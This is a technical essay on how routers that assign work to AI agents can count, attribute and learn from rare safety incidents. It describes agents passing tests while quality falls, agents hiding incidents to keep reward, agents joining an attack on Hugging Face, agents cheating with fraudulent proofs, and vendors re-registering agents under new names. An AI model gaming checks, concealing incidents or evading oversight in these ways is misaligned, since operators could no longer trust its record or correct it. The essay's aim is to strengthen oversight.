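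Reviewing flagged runs can't find the incidents the detector missed. At full traffic, Fast would cause about one missed incident a day, among roughly 9,900 unflagged runs, so checking a random sample of those runs would take a very long time to show whether the detector's hit rate is 90%. Staging known incidents in a sandbox and counting how many the detector catches is quicker, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

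Aiersilan and Savitt propose keeping the uncertainty in the label instead of forcing a yes or no. For a router, this means replacing I with h, the estimated probability of an incident:

$$r = Q(1-h)$$

With accurate probabilities, a flagged run by Fast at full traffic would get h = 0.083 and an unflagged one about 0.0001. Over many runs, these values average to Fast's true rate of 1 in 1,000. But they depend on that rate, which is what the operator is trying to find out. An operator who doesn't know the rate might apply a single probability, about 0.003 during the trial, to all flagged runs. Fast and Steady would then both appear to cause about three incidents per 100,000 runs, and the probabilistic label would hide the difference between them as completely as the flags did.

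Aiersilan and Savitt compute their label from a score v between −1 and 1. Task progress makes up 40% of the score, and rework, complaints from verifiers and the other party's engagement make up 20% each. The probability that an interaction is beneficial is then

$$P(\text{beneficial}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v}}$$

Even a perfect score gives only 0.88, which leaves a 12% chance of harm. Aiersilan and Savitt list the lack of calibration against human labels as a limitation. A router would need far finer probabilities to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

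Such labels seem better suited to detecting gradual decline. In a companion experiment, a simulated agent cut its costs by 98% while passing every pass/fail test, but the probabilistic measures detected its falling quality. Fast's problem is different, since nearly all of its runs are fine.

### When several agents share a run

Each run so far has had one agent, so the zero for an incident clearly belonged on that agent's record. If agents hand work to each other, the operator also has to decide which agent caused the incident.

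Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, use a team with three roles: a Planner that proposes steps, a Database agent that runs queries and an Analyst that interprets the results. Suppose a company asks this team to publish last month's sales totals. The Planner asks only for totals, but the Database agent also returns customers' addresses, and the Analyst publishes the whole file without checking it. The team has completed the task but leaked private data. Either the Database agent or the Analyst could have prevented the leak by doing its job properly.

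With Q = 1, five possible rules give the agents these rewards:

| Rule | Planner | Database agent | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for the last actor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero for the earliest decisive error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero for anyone whose correction would have prevented the leak | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deduct each agent's Shapley share of the blame | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving every agent on a task zero credit after an incident requires no investigation, but the Planner can lose credit for a leak it had no part in. If the router mixes partners at random, every candidate for the Planner's role is penalized for other agents' incidents about equally often. The comparison between planners then stays fair, though it takes more data. If one Planner always works with the same careless Database agent, the router can't separate their records.

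Blaming the last agent to act is just as easy, but in the example it lets the Database agent keep full credit and go on returning addresses. Errors also don't occur at a consistent point in a run. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that the decisive errors tend to come early in Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. In the longer runs that *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examines, they often come in the middle or later.

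The other three rules depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, defines an error as decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, with the earlier steps held fixed and the later ones free to adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame. For the leak, that is the Database agent's query, so the Analyst is not blamed even if checking the file was its job.

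Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a result among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be 1 if the leak still happens when the agents in S act as they did and correct versions replace the rest, and 0 otherwise. With n agents, the share of agent i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(P_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_{\pi,i}) \Big)$$

where π runs through the n! possible orders of the agents and P_{π,i} is the group that comes before agent i in that order. In effect, the formula adds the agents one by one and finds the share of orders in which agent i's arrival causes the leak. In three of the six orders it is the Database agent, and in the other three the Analyst. Each therefore gets half the blame, and the Planner gets none.

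Shapley shares always add up to the whole incident, which helps when two agents each cause the harm independently. If the Database agent and the Analyst had each published the addresses, correcting only one agent would not have prevented the leak. A rule based on one correction at a time would then assign no blame, whereas the Shapley shares would still be one half each.

However, the shares depend on what replaces an absent agent. If the replacement does nothing, removing the Planner stops the whole job, so the leak never happens. All three agents are then necessary for the incident, and each gets a third of the blame. Because a do-nothing replacement measures only whether an agent took part, an operator who wants to measure fault should use a competent replacement.

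The calculation also needs many replays, because three agents form eight possible groups and ten form 1,024. Yang and colleagues would replay the original log up to the absent agent's first turn and have the others regenerate their messages from there. If the agents can publish files or send money, these replays should run in a sandbox. Yang and colleagues apply Shapley values only to successful runs. For failures, they look for the first error and avoid penalizing later agents that try to repair it. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

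### How well automated attribution works

People take a long time to attribute failures, and they are sometimes unsure or disagree. Who&When has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Its three annotators spent about 84 hours on them, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. In AgentHallu, annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases, even though they had the correct answers.

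Language models were much worse at first. At best, Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. Later methods do better, but the improvement depends on whether the failures occurred naturally or were created by inserting errors. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Labels made this way are much more certain than labels made by reading old logs, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

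*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to work out which earlier information each step relied on and whether the agent used it faithfully. In one example, a program correctly names Braintree and Honolulu as the two U.S. presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, so the error starts with that agent. Adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing the flow of information alone.

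*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a simple ranking model on labeled failures. The model compares the entries within one log by their words and word fragments, including tool names and error messages, and picks the most suspicious entry.

| Method and test | Failures | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
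| Liu and colleagues, best model on AgentHallu | Natural | – | 41.1% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, TraceElephant | Natural | – | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, Who&When Pro | Inserted | – | 90.9% |

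The hand-built system in Who&When is also Magentic-One, a team of five agents, so BLADE's two results can be compared on the same system. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of failures when the error was inserted and 31.0% when it arose naturally. The tasks differ too, but the gap is so large that operators shouldn't expect the higher figure on live incidents.

Mistakes in using tools are especially hard to locate. The five commercial models in AgentHallu averaged 11.6% accuracy on them, and the best reached 19.4%. This is a problem for a router of agents because the agents' most harmful mistakes are likely to involve tools. Mistakes are also harder to locate in longer runs, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

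A router only needs to know which agent caused an incident, which is easier than finding the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Suppose a method names the right member of a three-agent team 60% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. Over 100 incidents caused by the same agent, that agent gets about 60 zeros and the others get about 20 each, which is enough to rank them. For a single incident, though, the method has a 40% chance of blaming the wrong agent, so the operator should have a person check the attribution before removing an agent because of it.

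All of these benchmarks consist of failed tasks or false answers. In the leak, the task succeeded, so there is no failure for a method to trace to its cause. An operator could use the same method to look for the cause of the harm, but its accuracy might be quite different.

### Incidents that come to light late

Sometimes nobody learns of an incident until long after the router has recorded the reward. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. A router handling 10,000 requests a day would have made at least 440,000 more choices before it could correct the reward for that run.

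Even a conspicuous incident can take days to trace to the agents involved. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026), OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

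LinUCB makes late corrections easy, because its statistics are running sums. Suppose run i had context x_i and the router credited agent a with reward r_i. If the run turns out to have been an incident, the operator subtracts its contribution:

$$b_a \leftarrow b_a - r_i x_i$$

A_a stays the same, because the agent did handle the request. In the browser example, suppose Fast's fourth job at first looks like a success. Its entries for browser jobs are then 5 and 4, and its estimated reward is 0.80. When someone discovers that the run also wiped the rest of the history, the correction lowers the second entry to 3 and the estimate to 0.60, the same values Fast would have had if the router had known at once.

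If the router uses forgetting, part of the old reward has already faded, and the operator should subtract only what remains:

$$b_a \leftarrow b_a - \gamma^{m} r_i x_i$$

Here m is the number of requests between run i and the agent's most recent update. With γ = 0.997, a correction after 1,000 requests removes only 5% of the original reward. Subtracting the full reward would remove 20 times what the run still contributes. If the operator also applies a penalty c for an incident, r_i + c replaces r_i in the formula.

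When a reviewer overturns a flag, the operator can use the same calculation in reverse to add back the credit that the run should have had. For either correction, the log must contain the context, the reward, the round number and the exact version of the agent. It must also record which runs the operator has already corrected, so that two reports of one incident don't lead to two deductions.

With forgetting, though, a correct adjustment can have almost no effect. After 440,000 requests at γ = 0.997, nothing measurable remains of the original reward. Even if old results lost half their weight only once a week, a correction after 44 days would remove about 1% of the original reward. The agent's estimated reward would hardly change, however serious the incident was. That is appropriate for estimating current task performance. But the operator has only just learned something important about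 the agent's safety, so the incident history should not fade on the same schedule as the reward.

Delayed detection also makes new agents look safer than established ones. Suppose half of all incidents come to light only after a month. At the end of a month-long trial, nearly all of these late discoveries are missing from Fast's record, while those from most of Steady's older runs have had time to surface. Fast would then appear to cause about half as many incidents as it does. To avoid this, the operator can compare only runs that are at least a month old, but must then wait another month for the answer.

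### Why an agent might not report

The people closest to an incident often have something to lose by reporting it. A vendor that earns money per job wants more traffic. If it trains its agent on the router's rewards, the agent will learn whatever behavior earns those rewards.

Zero credit for incidents gives an agent no reason to report them. If an agent notices that a job has become unsafe and stops to report it, the job remains undone and the agent earns 0. If it stays silent and finishes, it earns 0 if the detector catches the incident and 1 if not, so it never earns less than by reporting and earns more whenever the detector misses the incident.

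Partial credit for a safe stop can fix this. If the credit is w and the detector catches a share s of incidents, stopping is better on average when

$$w > 1 - s$$

A credit of 0.3 is enough to favor stopping if the detector catches 90% of incidents, but not if it catches 60%. Penalizing detected incidents also favors stopping, as long as safe stops are not penalized.

The operator needs a high charge to make the router avoid dangerous agents, but once an incident has happened, a high charge also gives vendors a strong reason to hide it. Suppose two agents both succeed on 95% of runs and cause an incident in 1 in 1,000. One reports all its incidents. The other reports none, and monitoring catches half of them. With a charge of 100, the honest agent averages about 0.85 and the silent one 0.90, so the router selects the silent one. Under zero credit alone, the difference would be only about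 0.0005.

One answer is an extra penalty for concealment. If a reported incident costs the agent c and audits uncover a share a of hidden ones, the penalty F for hiding an incident has to satisfy

$$aF > c$$

With c = 100 and audits that find 5% of hidden incidents, the penalty F must exceed 2,000 successful requests. A penalty that large probably has to come out of the vendor's payment or deposit, because the agent would already have lost all its traffic.

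Vendors can also improve an agent's safety record by avoiding difficult requests. This is good if the agent can't handle deletions and says so. It is a problem when a vendor claims broad abilities to attract work and then turns down whatever looks risky. The operator should record refusals and compare agents on the same kinds of request. Otherwise, an agent that takes only easy work will look safer than one that takes everything.

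### New names and false reports

Under LinUCB, a vendor can raise the score of an agent with a bad record by registering it under another name. In the browser example, a penalty of 29 for the incident lowered Fast's score to −4.75. Under a new name, Fast would have an estimated reward of 0 and an uncertainty bonus of 1, so its score would be 1.00, the same as Steady's. If each newcomer gets its own 1,000-run trial, every new name adds one expected incident.

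*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that assigns work partly by reputation and records each agent's cryptographic identity and a deposit, which the agent can lose as a penalty. A cryptographic identity shows that the same key holder has returned, but it doesn't stop a vendor from creating another key. The deposit is the stronger deterrent if it costs more than a clean record is worth. DART's main results concern agents that misbehave persistently or intermittently, not agents that return under new names.

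An operator that knows which vendor supplies each agent can tie the record and the exploration cap to the vendor instead of to the agent's name. But a vendor that has replaced a faulty model deserves some chance to show that the new one is better. The old record could count as a limited number of runs, as offline data does in a warm start, so that good results gradually outweigh it. The cap would still apply to all of the vendor's new agents combined.

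Rivals have the opposite incentive, because a false report about Steady may bring them its traffic. A larger charge works better against dangerous agents, but it also lets a rival harm a safe agent with fewer false reports. To lower Steady's average reward by 0.03, a rival would need more than 300 false reports a day under zero credit, about three a day with a charge of 100, and about two a week with a charge of 1,000.

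A report should therefore prompt a check against the log and not change the reward by itself. If the reported harm could be severe, the operator may have to suspend the agent during the check. Rivals can exploit these suspensions too, so reporters who repeatedly make false claims should lose the power to trigger them. This rule must distinguish lies from honest mistakes, because users who fear a penalty for being wrong will stop reporting.

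### A game about reporting

Casheekar and Tangirala study whether agents that have learned to stay silent can learn to report. In their October 2026 game, a team earns a shared reward for completed tasks. Each task has several witnesses, and any of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

Suppose one unsafe task is worth 1 to the team and has four witnesses, each with an expected fine of 0.375 for staying silent. If all four stay silent, the team gains 1 but expects 1.5 in fines, so it would do better if everyone reported. But if only one agent switches to reporting, the task stops, and the team loses 1 while avoiding only 0.375 in expected fines. Because no single switch looks worthwhile, the agents can all keep staying silent.

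If k witnesses share one probability p of staying silent, the expected reward is

$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

where B is the total benefit of the tasks and D the total expected fine when everyone is silent. Reporting is optimal once D exceeds B, but silence remains a trap until D exceeds kB. In the example, with B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, gradual training moves towards silence whenever p starts above about 0.72. The problem arises when agents share a policy and draw their actions independently, which could describe several copies of the same model.

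Giving the witnesses separate policies can reduce the fines needed to escape the trap. If the fines are high enough for one group to learn to report regardless of what the others do, its reports stop some of the tasks, so the remaining groups gain less from silence and need smaller fines. Casheekar and Tangirala prove that in one balanced family of games, the audits needed to guarantee escape cost k times as much for a fully shared policy as for one policy per role.

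The test used 24 simulated networks of 64 agents and 128 tasks, starting from teams that had already learned to stay silent. When witnesses of the same task had separate policies, 51.2% of unsafe tasks still went ahead, compared with 84.8% when the agents were in random groups of the same sizes. Only 9 of 48 runs with separate witnesses brought unsafe completions below 1% while finishing at least 90% of legitimate tasks. With twice the audit budget and audits designed for each grouping, the difference shrank to 4.8 percentage points and could have been zero.

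Audit placement also mattered. On 24 more networks, all with separate witnesses, agents completed 57.4% of unsafe tasks when audits were placed to start the chain of reporting, and 99.6% when the same budget was used only to deter coalitions. In the first set of networks, planning both the groups and the audits with the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks raised the rate from 51.2% to 66.5%, so the method depends on knowing who witnesses each task.

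A fully shared policy succeeded in all 48 runs when every agent acted on the same random draw, and in none when the draws were independent. With a shared draw, the whole team reports or stays silent together, so the trap disappears. In a real team with safe and unsafe tasks in progress at the same time, reporting together would stop both.

### Audits and protected reporting

The game assumes that an auditor can tell whether an agent kept quiet about unsafe work. This is the same detection problem again, and it makes audits an inefficient way to find incidents. If Fast handles all the traffic, the detector misses about one incident a day. An operator that audits 5% of runs at random checks about 500 a day and finds one of the missed incidents roughly every 20 days. Audits on this scale are useful mainly as a deterrent, so the penalty has to fall on someone who can change the agent's behavior.

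In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation, raising the share of audited interactions from zero to 50% left measured harm at about 0.30. But their agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to the threat of an audit, so the experiment couldn't have shown a deterrent effect. The paper also reports that strict rules cut total welfare by 40.2% without reducing harm below the level of an unregulated group. But the strict scenario had different payoffs and two extra agents, one opportunistic and one adversarial, so its rules may well have prevented some harm.

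Reports from agents can reveal incidents that audits would miss, because the agents involved are already reading the relevant messages. But this doesn't happen automatically. The evaluation group METR reviewed transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and found some agents that declined to join but none that tried to alert a person. In another experiment, which Casheekar and Tangirala also describe, 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs, and some complained about fraudulent ones. The cheating continued because no one read the complaints while the experiment ran and the agents couldn't remove fraudulent proofs themselves.

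Protected reporting needs at least someone to read the reports and a rule that reporters don't lose by making them. If the Planner stops the team from publishing customers' addresses, the Planner should get credit for that even though the job is unfinished. Casheekar and Tangirala mention a training method that rewards an honest confession separately and leaves the reward for the main answer unchanged. A router could likewise reward reports separately from task results, and only after someone has verified them. The reward for a report should stay below the reward for a clean run, or an agent could get more reward by causing incidents and confessing to them.

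## Learning from failures that are rare

A fairly safe agent causes almost no incidents for the router to learn from, so the operator would have little evidence even if reports were honest and the detector never erred. For simplicity, we assume from here on that the operator learns of every incident immediately, except where we discuss false flags.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose Fast completes 1,000 trial runs without an incident. That sounds reassuring, but an agent that causes an incident in 1 run in 1,000 has a 37% chance of doing the same. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's incident rate is below p, an operator needs so many clean runs that an agent with rate p would get through them at most 5% of the time:

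$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.001, this takes 2,995 clean runs. At 200 trials a day, that is 15 days, or 60 if four newcomers share the trials.

| Claim about the incident rate | Clean runs needed | At 200 trials a day | At 50 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days | 60 days |
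| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 days | 20 months |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4 years | 16 years |

Steady's rate is 1 in 100,000, so under the exploration cap any newcomer would take too long to show that it is as safe.

A shortcut for these figures is to put the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n clean runs, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons and credit it to the statistician Hanley. Even for 20 operations, it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000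 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

The 95% describes the test, not the chance that an agent that passes is safe. An agent with an incident rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes one time in 20, so if vendors submit 20 agents like Fast, the operator should expect one to pass. An operator who extends a trial after one incident needs about 4,740 runs in total, with no further incidents, to make the same claim. Allowing this extension raises the chance of passing an agent like Fast to 7.6%.

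The rule also assumes that runs are independent and carry the same risk, which is often wrong for agents. Suppose Fast is harmless on most days, but about one day in 50 a website it uses changes its layout, and 5% of Fast's runs that day cause an incident. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but a 15-day trial has a 74% chance of missing every such day, so Fast would pass about 74% of the time instead of 5%. To bring that back down to 5%, the operator would need to require 149 clean days, however many runs there were each day.

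Updates are also a problem. If the vendor replaces the model behind an agent every two weeks, no version lasts through a 15-day trial. The operator then has to decide whether two versions are similar enough to share a record, and can't tell that from the clean runs.

### Why the router learns reward before safety

Evidence about reward comes in much faster. Treat Steady's average reward, r₀ = 0.920, as known, and ask how many runs a conventional test would need to show that Fast's average of r₁ = 0.949 is different. For a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

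$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)}}{r_1 - r_0} \right)^2 \approx 610$$

That is about three days of trials. By then the evidence for Fast's higher reward would be convincing, but there is about a 54% chance that Fast would have had no incidents. A clean record over 610 runs rules out only incident rates above about 1 in 200.

The operator needs 1,609 runs, or eight days, for an 80% chance of seeing at least one incident from Fast. An agent as safe as Steady would have an incident in that many runs only 1.6% of the time, so one incident would be good evidence that Fast is less safe. The wait is longer for safer agents. If Fast's rate were 1 in 10,000, still ten times Steady's, the operator would need about 80 days for the same chance of seeing an incident, while the difference in reward would still show in about three days.

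Unlike a fixed test, a bandit can promote Fast well before 610 runs. With one kind of request and the LinUCB estimate at λ = 1, Fast's estimate passes Steady's at some point in Fast's first 50 runs about 85% of the time. The chance of an incident in those runs is under 5%, so Fast will usually be promoted before its first incident. After that, most of the missing evidence about its safety comes from runs with live users.

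### When bad luck comes early

The same arithmetic can also shut out a safe newcomer. If an agent's rewards average 0.95 after 10 runs, a single zero lowers the average by 0.086, to 0.864, which is below Steady's 0.920. After 1,000 runs, a zero lowers it by only 0.001. The newcomer needs 21 more runs at its old average to get back above Steady. Under a lottery, those runs take a few hours. With a penalty of 100 for the incident, the newcomer needs about 3,350 runs, or 17 days at 200 a day. A router that always picks the agent with the highest estimate would never give the newcomer those runs.

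Nearly all the early zeros on a safe agent's record will come from false flags and ordinary failures. A newcomer with Steady's incident rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident in its first ten runs. But if the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, the chance of at least one false flag in those ten runs is almost 10%. Ordinary failures are even more common.

A confirmed incident calls for a much stronger reaction. If the operator thought a newcomer equally likely to have Fast's incident rate or Steady's, one real incident in ten runs would make Fast's rate about 100 times as likely as Steady's. Under zero credit, all three events score zero. The router therefore overreacts to the false flag, and within 21 good runs it offsets the confirmed incident, the only one of the three that should have worried the operator.

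### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what has worked stops trying options that did badly at first, including some that were merely unlucky. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove won't jump on one again, even a cold one. The learner keeps choosing the options it overestimates and so corrects those estimates, but it doesn't correct its underestimates. Denrell and March show that this biases learning against risky options and new ones, and a new agent may well be both.

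An exploration cap reduces trials without necessarily ending them, so it matters whether the effect needs complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it doesn't. In his model, a learner first observes k results with average x̄₁, and then m more, where m is larger if the first results were good. If the true mean is μ, the average of all the results is expected to be

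$$\mu + \frac{k}{k+m}\,(\bar{x}_1 - \mu)$$

Suppose a learner samples an option whose true mean is 0. After two results, it takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average after the ten extra results, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after the one. If the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below the true mean. Denrell proves that the downward bias holds for any distribution of results, as long as better early results always lead to larger samples. The bias shrinks as the samples grow.

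Weighing the evidence properly removes only part of the problem. Denrell finds that Bayesian learners, who take sample size into account, are right on average. But with normal distributions, most of them still underestimate, and a minority of large overestimates offsets this in the average.

Suppose the router gives a newcomer with Fast's average reward ten runs, then 200 more if all ten succeed and ten more otherwise. Over many such newcomers, the average estimate would be 0.935 instead of 0.949, a difference of nearly half of Fast's lead over Steady. About 22% of these newcomers would stop after 20 runs with an estimate below Steady's and get no more runs to correct it.

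Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, use an earlier result of Denrell's to show when the effect takes over. Their learner chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more on average. Let α be the weight it gives to its latest result and β how closely its choices follow its estimates. In their example, it ends up avoiding the better option when

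$$\alpha(1+\beta) > 2$$

This requires a β above 19 when α = 0.1, but only above 3 when α = 0.5. In a router, forgetting acts like a higher α because it gives recent results more weight, and a tight cap on exploration acts like a higher β because it makes choices follow the estimates more closely. Together they make the effect worse.

Evidence that people behave this way is decent but not conclusive. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students each choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, so it paid slightly more on average. People tend to underweight rare outcomes, which favors the riskier button, whereas the hot stove effect favors the safe one. Fujikawa's students chose the riskier button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment,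 and he takes this as a sign that the two tendencies are about equally strong. Comparing two separate groups gives only weak evidence for that. The individual results are more suggestive, since seven students chose the riskier button no more than seven times, though two of them never tried it and so can't have been put off by a bad result.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, also describes a field study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less than others did. That fits the theory, but it would also fit executives who had learned something true about debt. For a router, Denrell's proof matters more than any of these studies because it applies to anything that averages its results and samples more of what looks good.

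*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar downward bias for many standard bandit algorithms. But *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) notes that this result covers a fixed agent at a fixed time. If an operator stops a trial when an agent looks good, or reports on whichever agent looks best, the error can go the other way. Suppose ten newcomers, all as risky as Fast, get 1,000 runs each. Three or four of them will probably have no incidents, and an operator who promotes one of those will have seen no incidents from an agent as dangerous as the rest.

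Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad. A floor on exploration involves the same tradeoff. The downside is small if a new agent has only failed a few tasks, but if it has deleted someone's files, the extra trials that could show it is safe also give it more chances to delete files again.

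### A trial with one infant in the control group

A 1985 medical trial showed how quickly adaptive allocation can settle on one treatment after very few failures. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues tested ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine outside the body does the work of the lungs. They selected newborns who had at least an 80% chance of dying under the best conventional treatment. They wanted a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants.

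Their solution was randomized play-the-winner, in which an urn starts with one ball for each treatment. Each infant gets the treatment on a randomly drawn ball, which then goes back in the urn. The urn also gains a ball for that treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies. Randomization stops once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind.

The first infant was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which brought the odds of assigning the next infant to ECMO to 3 to 1. The next eight infants were all randomly assigned to ECMO, and randomization then ended. Two more received ECMO without randomization. All eleven infants who received ECMO survived.

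Such a lopsided split was not unusual for this urn. If every infant survives with ECMO and dies without it, there is a 36% chance that no more than one of the first ten infants will be in the control group. Starting with three balls of each kind would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

Because the trial had only one control patient, the case for ECMO had to rest on outside evidence, mainly the death rate of more than 90% among similar infants at the same hospital before ECMO. After the trial, eight more infants received ECMO and survived. Bartlett and colleagues calculated from 19 survivals in a row, with 99% confidence, that the survival rate was at least 78.5%. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with survivals in place of clean runs and 1% in place of 5%.

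A decade later, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still described the treatment's value for mature newborns as controversial, because researchers interpreted the evidence differently, and reported a UK-wide trial to test it. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant* (2002), a review of four trials, found that ECMO reduced the risk of death by more than half, but that two of the trials were hard to interpret because of their unusual designs. The urn design had favored the better treatment, but it left too little evidence to persuade people who doubted the historical comparison.

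Bartlett and colleagues expected survival rates of about 90% and 10%, a difference large enough to show in a handful of cases. A router that promotes Fast after 12 good runs acts on about as many cases, but the difference is only three percentage points. Survival was also the only outcome that affected the urn. One infant on ECMO had a brain hemorrhage that caused severe damage, and died at 18 months. The trial counted this case as a success and added another ECMO ball to the urn.

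### How forgetting and averaging hide incidents

A router that discounts old runs also gradually loses the few incidents it has recorded. With Taberner-Miller's forgetting factor of 0.997, a run keeps only 5% of its weight after 1,000 requests, whether or not it had an incident. Even an agent that handles all the traffic never has a record worth more than 333 runs. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length is compatible with an incident rate of up to about 1 in 110, so a router with this much forgetting can never learn from its reward record that an agent is safer than that.

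A large penalty doesn't help for long. Suppose Fast is handling all the traffic when it has an incident and receives a penalty of 100. Its estimate drops by about 0.30, Steady takes over, and Fast goes back to one exploratory request in 50. The weight of Fast's old record shrinks with every request, while its new runs count in full. With average luck, Fast is ahead again after about 2,000 requests, or just under five hours, and has its next incident after another 1,000 requests or so. The two agents would keep trading places, with roughly three incidents a day, compared with one every ten days if Steady handled all the traffic.

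Keeping a separate log in which incidents don't lose weight with age avoids this. The operator can still stop counting an old incident against an agent once someone has shown that the cause of the incident is gone.

Averaging can also hide which requests lead to incidents. Suppose Fast causes incidents only when a user asks it to delete something. Deletions make up 2% of requests, and Fast causes an incident in 5% of them, so its overall rate is again 1 in 1,000. An operator who looks only at that average might accept or reject Fast for all requests. Sending deletions to other agents would prevent all of Fast's incidents and leave it eligible for the other 98% of requests.

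In principle, a contextual bandit can learn by itself that Steady is better for deletions. If the context has a separate entry for deletions, Fast's expected reward on them under zero credit is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is below Steady's 0.92. But at four deletions a day, it would take about 1,150 runs, or more than nine months, for Fast's average to fall clearly below Steady's, and Fast would have caused about 57 incidents by then. A person reading a count of incidents by request type would probably see the pattern after two or three incidents.

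It is harder to show from the count that an agent is safe. To claim that Fast's incident rate on deletions alone is below 1 in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 deletions without an incident, which take two years at four a day. Dividing the record into more kinds of request helps the operator locate the risk but leaves less evidence about each kind. It seems best to divide first by how bad an incident could be, and to keep harmless kinds of request in a shared record.

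### Severe harms that haven't happened yet

The worst outcomes are likely to be missing from the record altogether. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, study a hopeful version of this problem. An advertiser wants to find the advertisement that earns most, when nearly every showing earns nothing and a rare sale earns a great deal. For an event with rate p, each trial provides roughly this much information for telling p apart from another rate p′:

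$$D \approx p \ln\frac{p}{p'} + p' - p$$

If both rates are ten times lower, D is ten times smaller, and the advertiser needs ten times as many trials. Making each sale ten times as valuable keeps the average earnings the same but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

A harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs and cancels the value of 1,000 successful requests has the same expected loss per run as a harm that occurs once in a million runs and cancels the value of a million. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million runs without that harm, which is 300 days of the router's entire traffic or 41 years of capped trials.

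Better algorithms don't solve this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method runs 6 to 12 times faster than the standard one, but it needs 1% to 13% more trials. It also requires an upper limit on the reward from each option. An advertiser can get that limit from the product's price, but an operator seldom knows the most damage an agent could do, and without a limit on damage, a clean record can't show that the expected loss is small. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of some unseen harm is probably below 1 in 1,000, but if one occurrence would lose a million requests, the expected loss could still be as high as 1,000 requests per run.

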